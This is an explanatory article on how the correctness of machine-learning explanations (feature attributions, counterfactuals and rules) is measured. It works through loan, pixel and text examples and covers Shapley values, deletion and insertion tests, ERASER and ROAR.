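# Measuring whether explanations are correct beyond tabular classification

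## What correctness metrics measure on tables

A machine-learning model is a function that takes an input, such as a loan application, and returns an output, such as a decision. Training on past examples sets the function's parameters, and many models in use have too many parameters for anyone to follow how an input leads to an output. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to explain such models in a way people can use. Much of its work concerns input-output explanations, which describe how a model's output depends on its input without making claims about the steps inside the model. An example is "The refusal was mostly due to the applicant's debt."

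Such a statement can be false. Many of the programs that produce explanations are approximate, and *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate XAI, notes that different methods can give conflicting explanations for the same model and input. Inspecting an explanation by eye does not show whether it is correct. If it gives an applicant's age a surprisingly large weight, the explanation may be wrong, or the model may really depend on age. A correctness metric instead gives a score, which the tester computes by running the model on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the explanation.

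Most of these metrics are easiest to define for a classifier that takes one row of a table with named columns and returns a label. Lending is the standard example, partly because US law has long required "principal reason" explanations. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) groups these with newer methods that also pick out a few features without disclosing the model.

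### Soundness and completeness

*Correct Explanations and How to Define Them* (Singh, Cyras and colleagues, 2025) divides correctness into soundness and completeness. An explanation method is sound if the model behaves as its explanations describe, and complete if it can produce an explanation for the model's output on any input. A method that explains only the easy cases could be sound but far from complete. Returning a random explanation for every input would make a method complete, but the explanations would be worthless.

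The framework covers three forms of explanation. A feature attribution, which Singh and colleagues call feature importance, scores each input feature by its importance to an output. A counterfactual is a changed version of the input that receives a different, specified output. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, describe counterfactuals as answers to "why not" questions. A rule is an if-then statement that predicts the output wherever its conditions hold. Singh and colleagues define soundness and completeness for each form, with at least one metric for each of the six pairings. They treat correctness as a matter of degree, which the metrics measure.

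Earlier work from the same group dealt only with counterfactuals. It began with Vandita Singh's master's thesis at Uppsala University, *Explainable AI Metrics and Properties for Evaluation and Analysis of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021). In *Explainability Metrics and Properties for Counterfactual Explanation Methods*, Singh, Cyras and Inam (2022) described a pipeline that trains a classifier on a data set, generates counterfactuals for it and scores them. They criticized existing metrics as tied to particular methods and sometimes hard to interpret. In their experiments, some of the generated counterfactuals failed at the basic task of reaching the desired class. A later thesis by Akram, *User Preference-Based Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanation Methods*, extended an earlier proof-of-concept tool with a module that maps properties to metrics. Akram also co-authored the 2025 paper.

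Other writers use the word "completeness" differently. In *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) it means how well one explanation generalises, which a tester can measure as the fraction of instances to which the explanation applies. Most work on rules calls that fraction coverage. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) uses "completeness" in the same way and describes a trade-off in which counterfactual methods generally favour soundness over completeness, while methods that summarise data into an attribution score do the reverse. Dembinsky and colleagues use "completeness" for how much of the model's reasoning an explanation captures, and "coverage" for having an explanation for every input, which is close to what Singh and colleagues mean by completeness. They combine completeness and correctness under the heading of fidelity because, they argue, nobody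 can cleanly separate the two in practice. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), Subhash, Chen and colleagues found that researchers across the field use one term for several quantities and several terms for the same quantity.

### One refusal, explained three ways

Standard formulas for testing all three forms exist independently of the Singh framework. This section uses the ones Dembinsky and colleagues catalogue. A small example shows how they work.

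A lender scores each applicant as income − 2 × debt, in thousands, and approves the loan if the score is at least 20. An applicant aged 30 with an income of 50 and a debt of 20 scores 50 − 40 = 10, so the lender refuses. The table includes age, but the formula doesn't use it. A tester normally wouldn't know the formula, but here it serves as a ground-truth explanation, a known right answer for checking each metric's results.

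The usual way to test an attribution is to remove one feature by replacing its value with a baseline, then run the model again and record the change in its output. The two common baselines are zero and the average row of the table (say, an income of 55, a debt of 10 and an age of 40).

| Feature replaced | Score, average baseline | Decision | Score, zero baseline | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
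| none | 10 | refuse | 10 | refuse |
| income | 15 | refuse | −40 | refuse |
| debt | 30 | approve | 50 | approve |
| age | 10 | refuse | 10 | refuse |

Age has no importance under either baseline, so an attribution that gives it any weight is wrong. Debt counts against the applicant under both. The contribution of income depends on the baseline. Measured from the average, income contributes 10 − 15 = −5 and counts slightly against the applicant, who earns a little less than average. Measured from zero, it contributes 10 − (−40) = +50 and counts strongly in favour. Each number is correct for its own baseline, so an attribution can't be tested unless its baseline is stated.

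Some metrics compare the attributions with the observed changes, feature by feature or in groups, using a correlation or a mean squared error. With the zero baseline, the true attributions for income, debt and age are 50, −40 and 0, and their correlation with the observed changes is 1. A false explanation that moves all of debt's weight onto age, giving 50, 0 and −40, still has a correlation of 0.61. The number alone doesn't make it obvious whether 0.61 is a bad score, and Dembinsky and colleagues remark that few metrics come with a threshold for what counts as good.

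A larger family of metrics removes features in the order that the explanation ranks them. With the average baseline, removing debt alone flips the decision, so debt is necessary for the refusal. The tester can also keep one feature and replace the rest. If only the debt of 20 stays, the score is 55 − 40 = 15 and the lender still refuses, so debt is also sufficient. If only the income of 50 stays, the score is 50 − 20 = 30 and the lender approves. Removal can mislead even on a table like this one. Suppose the lender consulted two credit registers and refused whenever either showed a large debt. If both did, removing one entry would not change the refusal, so each entry would look unimportant even though together they decide the case.

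The completeness of an attribution method describes which inputs it can produce a result for. LIME, a widely used method, generates slightly altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. For an applicant with an income of 10 and a debt of 40, the score is −70 and every nearby copy also gets a refusal. With only one label in the sample, LIME cannot estimate the features' influence, and a tester would count that applicant as a gap. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) uses "completeness" for an unrelated requirement, that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. The lender's numbers also meet this requirement, since −5 − 20 + 0 = −25 for an applicant whose score of 10 is 25 below the average row's score of 35.

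Counterfactuals are simpler to check, because the tester only has to feed the changed input to the model and look at the output. With the debt lowered to 15, the score is 50 − 30 = 20 and the lender approves, so this counterfactual is valid. With the debt lowered only to 16, the score is 18 and the lender still refuses. The usual soundness metric is the fraction of a method's counterfactuals that are valid. Finer versions use the model's confidence in the target label instead of a yes or no.

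Validity is easy to satisfy, since even "earn 500 and owe nothing" is valid. Testers also measure sparsity, the number of features changed, and proximity, the distance between the counterfactual and the original input. The choice of distance measure matters even with two columns. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes, cutting debt by 5 is the nearest way to approval. If it is straight-line distance, raising income by 2 and cutting debt by 4 is nearer, at about 4.5 against 5. If debt is recorded in hundreds while income stays in thousands, raising income by 10 thousand is nearer than cutting debt by 5 thousand under either measure. These scores can also mislead when used to compare methods, because many counterfactual generators search for close inputs by design. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that grading generators on the quantity they optimise is circular.

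To measure completeness, the tester checks whether every refused applicant gets a counterfactual. Suppose the method may change only the debt. No change it makes can get an applicant with an income of 15 approved, because even with no debt the score is only 15. The method leaves such applicants without an explanation, even if every counterfactual it produces is valid.

The third form is the rule. "Income below 60 and debt at least 20 means refusal" is sound, because anyone who meets both conditions scores below 60 − 40 = 20. If incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and debts from 0 to 40, independently of each other, the lender refuses 60% of applicants and the rule covers 30%, half of those refused. It does not explain the refusal of an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, for example. Dropping the debt condition doubles the coverage to 60%, but "income below 60 means refusal"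 is right for only 83% of the applicants it covers. With continuous amounts, no finite set of sound rules of this type covers every applicant, because such rules mark out rectangles and the lender's boundary is a slanted line.

A sound rule can still be a poor explanation of the decision. Adding "and age below 40" to the first rule leaves it sound and only narrows it. Another metric in the catalogue tests whether the output changes when the input no longer meets a rule's conditions. If the applicant's debt falls from 20 to 19, the rule no longer applies, but the score is 12 and the lender still refuses. The rule gives sufficient conditions for refusal but doesn't show what would reverse it.

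Methods in use produce unsound explanations more often than the lender example might suggest. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) builds rules that compare features with the applicant's own values, such as "income at most 50 and debt at least 20". It requires each rule to be globally consistent, which means the rule must hold for every possible input and not only for the rows in a database. Rules from two established methods, Anchor and MinSetCover, often failed that test.

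### What the example took for granted

The lender's table supplied several things without which none of these tests would have run.

The table had named columns, so the tester could change "debt" alone and the applicant could recognise it as a single quantity. Even here, changes to a column do not always correspond neatly to real actions. An applicant who takes on extra work to pay off a debt, for example, also changes the income column. Barocas and colleagues identify the belief that a model's features match real actions as one of the hidden assumptions of this approach.

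Each value also had a replacement. A debt of 10 is ordinary, so a row containing it still describes a plausible applicant. The zero baseline was less realistic because it included an applicant aged zero. That row is an off-distribution input, meaning one unlike the data a model was trained on, and a learned model's output there may reveal little about its normal behaviour. The zero baseline caused no problem here because the lender's formula is so simple.

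Measuring proximity required a usable distance between two inputs. Both columns were in the same currency, so one could be calculated, subject to the reservations about units above. The output was a discrete label, so it was clear what "the decision changed" meant. The attribution tests implicitly relied on the score behind the label. If they had used only the labels, replacing income would have shown no effect.

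The last assumption is that the explanation yields predictions that someone can check. Rules and counterfactuals do this directly, but attributions do not, as Subhash and colleagues observe, because a list of importance numbers does not specify how to compute an output. Testers instead run the model on an input that keeps only the highly ranked features, which again requires baseline values for the rest. The lender's attributions seemed informative about other inputs only because the formula is linear. At a different lender, raising debt from 10 to 20 might also lower the score by 20 points, but with the whole drop between 10 and 12. The attribution for debt would still be −20, but cutting the debt from 20 to 15 would not change the score.

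*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves a general limit on methods whose attributions sum to the output difference and which treat features separately when the model has no interactions between them. These include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common methods. For even mildly rich model classes, and without strong extra assumptions about the learning algorithm or the data, such attributions do not guarantee that a user will do better than random guessing at inferring how the model would behave on changed inputs. An attribution can therefore be correct for one input and one baseline but support very few conclusions beyond them.

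### Whether the metrics depend on the data

Researchers disagree about how much these preconditions matter. Dembinsky and colleagues are more optimistic. They reviewed 1,459 papers, kept 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one, and merged more than 400 individual metrics into 41 groups. They did not sort the groups by data format because they judged that most metrics do not depend on the model or on whether the data are tables, images or graphs. They take a similar view of tasks, arguing that the metrics can in principle be used for models that generate content, with some substitutions, such as likelihood in place of accuracy.

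They sort by explanation type. Counterfactuals count as example explanations, and rules count as white-box surrogates, which are simpler, readable models that imitate the one under study. Concept explanations describe outputs through higher-level properties, such as a visual pattern, rather than single features.

| Type of explanation | Metric groups with reported use | Including groups judged adaptable |
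|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions | 25 | 25 |
| Example explanations | 15 | 25 |
| White-box surrogates | 11 | 21 |
| Concept explanations | 6 | 22 |
| Natural-language explanations | 2 | 17 |

The gap between the two columns roughly shows how much of the claimed generality is still a proposal. For explanations in ordinary language, the reviewers included 15 of the 17 groups because they think these could be adapted, but they describe such uses as unvalidated and ran no experiments. Eighteen groups directly measure fidelity, but only two measure coverage, the closest property to what Singh and colleagues call completeness. Dembinsky and colleagues say this is because coverage is easy to quantify, which is plausible for attributions but less so for rules.

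Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, draw on earlier surveys to argue that many metrics originated with images or neural networks and do not always suit tables. *Position: XAI Needs Formal Notions of Explanation Correctness* makes a sharper objection, that popular faithfulness metrics encourage methods to credit features that are statistically independent of what the model is meant to predict. This objection partly concerns a different standard from soundness in the Singh framework, which is about the model alone. If the lender's formula included shoe size, an explanation that credited it would be sound, however little shoe size has to do with repayment. The objection still applies when someone uses a sound explanation to learn about borrowers.

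The dispute over data formats depends largely on what one takes a metric to be. The formula "the fraction of counterfactuals that change the label" is the same for a table and a photograph. But Dembinsky and colleagues treat the distance function and the method of perturbing the input as interchangeable parts of their formulas, and they acknowledge that the choice of perturbation can significantly affect both the results and their interpretation. Someone who reads a score therefore needs to know which parts were used. Evidence that one choice works on loan applications is not evidence that another works on photographs, even if the formula is the same.

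An explanation method's scores can vary even from one table to another. Pereira and colleagues tested LIME, Kernel SHAP (a version of SHAP that works with any model) and Feature Ablation, which removes features one at a time, on 32 tabular data sets. They used five metrics: two of faithfulness to the model, two of stability under small changes to the input, and one of how many features share the credit. Their software library offered one of the faithfulness metrics, Selectivity, only for images, so they reshaped each row into an image and treated each column as a pixel. They left out localisation metrics, which check whether an explanation concentrates on the right region, because a row has no regions. Models that predicted better did not consistently get better explanations. Explanation quality appeared to depend mainly on the complexity of the data set and the distribution of its features,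 so a good score for LIME on one table is weak evidence that it will score well on another.

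## What counts as a feature

In the lender's table, a feature was a column. More generally, a feature is the unit to which an explanation assigns importance, and it need not match the model's raw input values. A raw value might be the brightness of one pixel, one token of text (a word or part of a word), one sample in a time series or one node in a graph. An explanation of a bird classifier can score each pixel separately, or it can give a single score to the thousands of pixels that show a wing.

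A concept is a property that recurs across inputs, such as yellow plumage. *MELODY* (Chan, Nonato and colleagues, 2020) relies on such shared properties to summarise explanations over whole data sets. It uses representative patches for images and topics for text, so that "good" and "great" count together. Even for tables, it uses ranges, such as precipitation of at least 90%, rather than columns alone. A tester can blur the wing in one photograph straight away, but before removing yellow plumage, they must decide which pixels count as yellow plumage.

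### Why only tables come with units

Whoever assembled the lender's table had already decided that "debt" was one quantity. But one feature can also span several columns. Many models need a category such as housing split into columns of zeros and ones, one each for "owns", "rents" and "other". Changing one of these columns alone could produce an applicant who both owns and rents. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) therefore treats such columns as a single "super-feature" and replaces them all at once.

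Images have no predefined features, so testers have to choose them. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, and changing one rarely affects the model's output. Testers can instead divide the image into square patches or into superpixels, which *A Modified Perturbed Sampling Method for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanation* (2020) defines as groups of connected pixels with similar colours or grey levels. With superpixels, the explanation uses a list with a one for each superpixel that is present and a zero for each that is absent, while the model still takes pixels as input.

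The size and shape of the unit both affect the result. LIME hides a superpixel by painting it in its own average colour. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) points out that smaller segments tend to be more uniform in colour, so painting them over changes the image less. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which studies models that spot AI-generated or edited pictures, concludes that the choice of unit matters more than the method that computes the scores. The evidence in that task is spread across the frame, and a square grid can cut an edited object into pieces. This conclusion comes from one task, but many evaluations don't examine their choice of unit at all.

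In text, a feature can be a token, word, phrase, sentence or paragraph. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020) calls this choice a "crucial, often overlooked hyper-parameter" and confirms an earlier finding that sentence-level explanations are more robust than word-level ones. However, a sentence's score doesn't show which word mattered. *Local Explanations and Self-Explanations for Assessing Faithfulness in black-box LLMs* (2024) describes one tool that lets users define the units by hand and another, PartitionSHAP, that builds a hierarchy of groups.

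The rule for forming groups can also change a faithfulness score. *SyntaxShap* (2024) groups tokens by grammar, whereas the Partition method groups them by how strongly they interact. On sentences of 5 to 15 tokens, SyntaxShap's explanations of two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, were more faithful than Partition's. On GPT-2, however, two methods that remove tokens independently scored higher than SyntaxShap.

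### Three pixels

A small calculation shows how the unit enters an attribution. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players join one at a time, each receives the change in payoff on joining, and the Shapley value is a player's average over all possible orders. For a model, the players are features and the payoff is the output. In symbols, feature *i* out of *n* receives

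φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out *i*, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present.

Suppose a model outputs 1 if pixels A, B and C are all on, and 0 otherwise. If the pixels are turned on one at a time, the output changes only with the last one. Each pixel comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

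If the tester merges A and B into one unit, two players remain. Each comes last in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2. Pixel C's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2 and the pair's share falls from 2/3 to 1/2, although the model is the same. If the model needed 100 pixels and the tester merged 99 of them, the remaining pixel's share would rise from 1/100 to 1/2.

The lender's formula could not have revealed this problem, because it adds separate terms for income and debt, and a merged unit would get the sum of their contributions. The proofs in *groupShapley* (2021) assume similar conditions, namely that the model is a sum of separate terms, one per group, and that the groups are statistically independent. Under those conditions, a group's value equals the sum of its members' values. The three-pixel model breaks the first condition when C is in a different group from A and B.

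Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, observe that there is no theory for choosing between pixels and regions, or between tokens and words. They break the output into interactions, which are effects that depend on a particular set of inputs, and show that the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its members. Their own measure credits a group in proportion to the number of original inputs it contains. In the three-pixel case, the pair gets 2/3 and C keeps 1/3.

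That repair still depends on what the smallest unit is. In their example, "raining cats and dogs", a model may respond only to the complete idiom. If the text is split into four words, "raining" gets 1/4 of the effect. If it is split into five tokens, with "rain" and "-ing" separate, those two together get 2/5.

Zheng and colleagues also test whether a proposed group suits the model. One score, from 0 to 1, compares the interactions that involve the whole group with all those that involve any part of it. For BERT-large, a language model they trained to classify film reviews, "mesmerizing performances" scored 0.743, while "rivaling blair", which cuts the film title "Blair Witch" in half, scored 0.425. Such a test can expose a bad group, but merging even a good group can change the Shapley values of other features. The pair A and B would score 1 because the model's only interaction contains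 them both, yet merging them still changes the value of C.

Another response is to score sets of features directly. Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, argue that merging variables into larger features doesn't reveal which combination was responsible. They measure how far fixing a set of values moves the output's probability distribution towards the observed result, then look for the smallest set that fully explains it. Suppose a system fails only when both of its components fail, and they fail independently 10% and 80% of the time. After a system failure, the component that fails less often scores 0.9, the other scores 0.1 and the pair scores 1. If both components are working, each scores 1 and so does the pair, because either is enough to keep the system running. By design, the individual scores need not sum to the pair's score.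 However, the number of combinations to search grows exponentially with the number of features.

### Comparing tokens, pairs and spans

The phrase "the most important features" is also ambiguous when units differ in size. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) notes that LIME shows ten words by default, while SHAP, in the paper's set-up, scores every word. Comparing the top five words from each would at least equalise the amount of text, unlike comparing five words with five phrases.

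*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) addresses this problem for tasks with two pieces of text. In SNLI, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The task in FEVER is the same, but with a claim and its evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, reprints the study with its scientific content unchanged, so the results are still for BERT-base and BART-base, both small by current standards.

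The study compares three kinds of explanation. The first scores single tokens. The second scores token interactions, which are pairs of tokens with one from each text. The third scores span interactions, which are pairs of phrases. An algorithm finds the phrases by treating the tokens as a network and looking for clusters of strongly linked tokens. It then gives each resulting pair of phrases the average score of the token pairs inside it. The top item contains one token in the first kind of explanation, two in the second and more than two in the third.

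In the removal tests, Sun and colleagues base the number of tokens on the highest-ranked span pairs. If the top three span pairs contain nine different tokens, the single-token test uses the nine highest-ranked tokens, and the token-pair test uses enough pairs to reach nine different tokens. Masking the selected tokens tests necessity, which the study calls comprehensiveness, and keeping only those tokens tests sufficiency. A random selection of the same size serves as a control.

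They adapted three further measures:

- **Agreement with human annotations** uses the same token budget and compares the explanation with what people marked as important, either token by token or pair by pair.
- **Simulatability**, which asks whether explanations help a second model predict the first one's outputs, also gives each kind of explanation the same number of distinct tokens.
- **Complexity** is the entropy of the importance scores, which is low when a few items hold most of the weight. Here the adjustment equalises the number of items, so ten phrases count the same as ten tokens even though they take longer to read.

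Sun and colleagues made twelve comparisons, one for each combination of two data sets, two models and three ways of computing importance. Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in seven and token pairs in five. Spans were never best, which the researchers attribute to the extra words that make a phrase coherent but do not affect the prediction. Spans had the best sufficiency in seven comparisons and, by the study's count, the best simulatability in nine. Spans improved the second model's predictions by up to 7.9 points of F1, an accuracy measure, although the detailed results include a gain of 8.3 for single tokens. Spans and single tokens usually had lower complexity than token pairs.

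The agreement results depend heavily on the unit of comparison. For BERT on SNLI, span explanations built from the model's attention weights scored 78.3% when the tester compared tokens and 57.4% when the tester compared pairs. The pair score is more impressive because random spans scored only 33.8% on pairs, compared with 77.0% on tokens. The explanations therefore beat chance by about 24 points on pairs and 1 point on tokens. Neither score measures soundness, since an explanation can match people's reasoning and still be false of the model.

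The token budget makes the removal tests fairer, but it also discards the links between tokens in pair explanations. The tester flattens pairs into a set of tokens, so a pair explanation and a single-token explanation that select the same tokens get identical scores. The tests therefore don't check whether the model connects "Rodney" in a claim with "Rodney" in the evidence.

### Images and text together

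That omission is more serious for models that read images and text together. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) describes a system that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. A conventional explanation produces a heatmap of the lungs and, separately, highlights "cough" in the notes. Both look reasonable, but they don't show whether the system combined the two sources or relied on the word alone.

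A tester can check whether the model ignores the X-ray by replacing the whole image with a neutral one. If the output doesn't change, the model ignored the X-ray. Interaction between the X-ray and the notes is harder to capture. Suppose one model outputs 1 only if the X-ray shows an opacity and the notes mention a cough, while another adds 1/2 for each. If the X-ray and the notes are each treated as one feature, and both findings are present, both models give each feature a Shapley value of 1/2. The tester can see the difference only by supplying one source at a time, in which case the first model outputs 0 and the second outputs 1/2.

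The choice of unit also determines how much credit each source gets. If the opacity covers nine patches and the first model needs all nine, scoring patches and words separately gives the X-ray 9/10 and the notes 1/10. Treating the X-ray as one unit restores the even split. A claim such as "the model relied mostly on the image" could therefore result from how the image was divided into patches.

Agarwal proposes three requirements for multimodal explanations. An explanation should show how removing one source changes the explanation of the other, capture the sources' combined predictive power, and stay stable under small changes to either source. Agarwal supports these requirements mainly with argument and illustrative examples, so it remains unclear how well they would work as metrics.

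### Fixing the units in advance

A tester can avoid much of this trouble by choosing the units before seeing any explanation and comparing only scores that use those units. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into non-overlapping blocks, using a grid, superpixels or an atlas, then averages the attributions within each block and ranks the blocks. Its superpixels come from an edge map averaged over the test images, so the boundaries do not depend on any one explanation. Every method is then scored on the same regions, and nobody can improve a score by redrawing them afterwards.

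Even so, the choice can determine which method wins. In the three-pixel example, suppose one method gives A, B and C 1/3 each, and another gives them 1/2, 0 and 1/2. Judged on single pixels, the first is exactly right and the second wrongly gives B no credit. If the tester instead fixes A and B as one unit and adds up the scores inside it, the first method gives 2/3 and 1/3, and the second gives 1/2 and 1/2. The correct Shapley values for these units are 1/2 and 1/2, so the second method now wins, even though the tester followed the rule both times.

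Some comparisons cannot keep to one definition of a feature. Two language models may split the same sentence into different tokens, so their explanations cannot be compared token by token. They could be compared word by word, but the tester would then have to add up the token scores within each word, the same step that reversed the ranking of the two methods.

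## Removing a feature from an image or a text

After choosing the units, a tester checks an attribution mostly by removing some of them and measuring how the model's output changes. In the lender's table, removing a feature meant replacing its number with a different one. A photograph has no neutral value for a wing, and deleting a word from a sentence makes a different sentence, so the tester must decide what to put in the gap. A poor choice can produce a score that has little to do with the explanation.

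### Deletion, insertion and the ERASER formulas

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two removal tests for image classifiers in *RISE*, deletion and insertion. They wanted to avoid judging explanations by comparing them with boxes people had drawn around objects. If a model recognises a car partly by the road, a correct explanation highlights the road, but that comparison counts this as a mistake.

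The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels or patches from most to least important, according to the explanation.
2. Remove them in that order, a few at a time, by overwriting them with a baseline value.
3. After each removal, run the model and record its probability for the class it first predicted.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction removed and take the area under the curve.

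A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a large area is good there.

Suppose a photograph has four patches, showing a wing, a beak, some sky and a branch, and a model gives the whole picture a 0.9 probability of showing a bird. Covering the wing or the beak lowers the probability by 0.4 each, and covering the sky or the branch doesn't change it. The ranking wing, beak, sky, branch produces the deletion curve 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, which has an area of 0.30. The reverse ranking produces 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, which has an area of 0.70. On insertion, the first ranking has an area of 0.70 and the reverse has 0.30. The result also depends on where the tester stops. Most studies delete or insert every pixel, but *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion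 Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) lists some that use only 3.6%, 30% or 50% of them, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

For text, the usual formulas come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven data sets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Such a passage is called a rationale. If an explanation selects a rationale r from a text x, and m(x)ⱼ is the model's probability for the class j that it predicts from the full text, then

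comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

where x \ r is the text without the rationale. Comprehensiveness is the confidence the model loses when the rationale goes, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the confidence it loses when only the rationale stays, so a low value is good, despite the name. The formulas work equally well on patches. For the bird, the wing and beak together have a comprehensiveness of 0.8 and a sufficiency of 0. The wing alone scores 0.4 on both.

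An attribution scores every token and does not say where the rationale ends. DeYoung and colleagues either cut it off at the average length of the human rationales or average over several cut-offs:

(1 / (|B| + 1)) × Σ [ m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ rₖ)ⱼ ], for k from 0 to |B|

Here B holds five cut-offs, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and rₖ contains the tokens up to the k-th cut-off. Sufficiency is averaged in the same way. On film reviews, LIME's rankings had an average comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.129 for the model's attention weights and 0.058 for random rankings. The attention weights matched the human rationales better, at 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME, so the words that people found convincing were not the ones whose removal affected the model most.

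### What goes in the gap

The notation x \ r doesn't specify what replaces the removed pixels, and an image model needs a value for every pixel. Testers paint the region black or grey, blur it, add noise or crop the picture. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that these methods can introduce false evidence. If the tester restores an oval region on a plain canvas, for example, the classifier may label the picture a balloon. They therefore start insertion from a blurred image, which avoids sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, since a good classifier can often infer a small blurred region from its surroundings. They explain that in deletion "the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". This is an awkward aim for a test of importance, because a grey patch may fool the classifier either by hiding the wing or by looking unlike its training images.

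The starting point also favours some explanations over others. Deletion starts from the real photograph and stays fairly close to it at first, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary image. In *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which used a black image for insertion, sharper importance maps scored better on deletion and more spread-out maps scored better on insertion. The paper recommends deletion, the test on which its own method does best.

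Text has no better default. Deleting "not" from "not a good film" leaves a fluent phrase, but deleting half the words of a review leaves fragments. A mask token keeps the remaining words in place, but the classifier's training for its task may not have included one. The resulting scores can be hard to interpret. In the ERASER results for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME's sufficiency was −0.154, so the model was more confident with only the selected words than with the whole passage. The rest of the passage may have counted against the answer, or the model may react oddly to fragments. *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explainable language models by Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), still describes the right baseline for removing words as unclear.

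Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network can lose just because altered images are unlike its training data. They overwrote a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. A network that classified 76.7% of the intact photographs correctly was right on only 0.5% of the damaged ones. When they trained new networks on photographs with the same kind of damage, accuracy was 63.5%. The remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the information needed, so most of the first network's drop in accuracy occurred because the damaged photographs were off-distribution.

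A tester can avoid such inputs by making only tiny changes. Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, treat an importance map as a linear formula and check how well it predicts the model's output on slightly altered copies of the image. Deletion moved their images roughly 100 times as far from the originals as these alterations did, even though the researchers deleted no more than 50% of the pixels. But with random alterations, four quite different explanation methods all had an average error that rounded to 0.00, so the test couldn't distinguish them. It also doesn't show what would happen if the wing were not there, which is what most people want to know.

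### When either of two patches is enough

Removing a feature can fail to show its importance when the model can use another feature instead, as with the lender's two credit registers. This is normal in photographs, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Suppose the bird model outputs 0.9 if the wing or the beak is visible, and 0.1 if neither is. Covering either patch alone doesn't change the output, so both look unimportant.

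Removing patches cumulatively helps only in part:

| Ranking | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| wing, beak, sky, branch | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| wing, sky, branch, beak | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| sky, branch, wing, beak | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Ranking the wing first improves the deletion score only if the beak comes soon after. The deletion test therefore doesn't distinguish an explanation that found half the evidence from one that ranked the background first. An explanation can do well on the insertion test by finding the wing, whether or not it also finds the beak. Neither result comes from a poor baseline value, so filling the gap more naturally would not change the table. The ERASER formulas have the same limitation. The wing alone gets a perfect sufficiency of 0 but also a comprehensiveness of 0, and only negative comprehensiveness scores are worse.

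### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) so that the network would be tested on the kind of altered images it was trained on. The procedure uses the explanation method under test to rank the pixels of every training and test image. It replaces a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. If the explanation method is good, accuracy should fall sharply, because the removed pixels are the ones the task requires. By this standard, many popular methods did no better than a random ranking. Two that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better.

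ROAR takes a lot of computing time. The study needed 540 altered data sets and trained five networks for each method at each level of removal. A more basic problem is that ROAR no longer tests the original model. Suppose a model relies only on wings, but every bird in the training photographs also shows its beak. If an explanation correctly identifies the wings, ROAR paints over them, the new network learns to use beaks instead, and accuracy stays high. The correct explanation then gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, and they test several levels of removal in the hope of seeing a sudden drop.

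Hooker and colleagues' demonstration on artificial data shows that the two questions can have very different answers. It used 16 features, of which only four contained information about the label, and a ranking that put the other 12 first. When features were removed in that order, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until the informative features began to be removed. Hooker and colleagues count the result with retraining as correct, because the ranking was bad. But all 16 features shared a source of noise, and a least-squares model, the kind they fitted, can use the 12 to cancel that noise in the other four. Such a model does depend on the 12. Under the Singh framework's idea of soundness, an explanation that gave them some weight would be right, and the test without retraining was also partly right.

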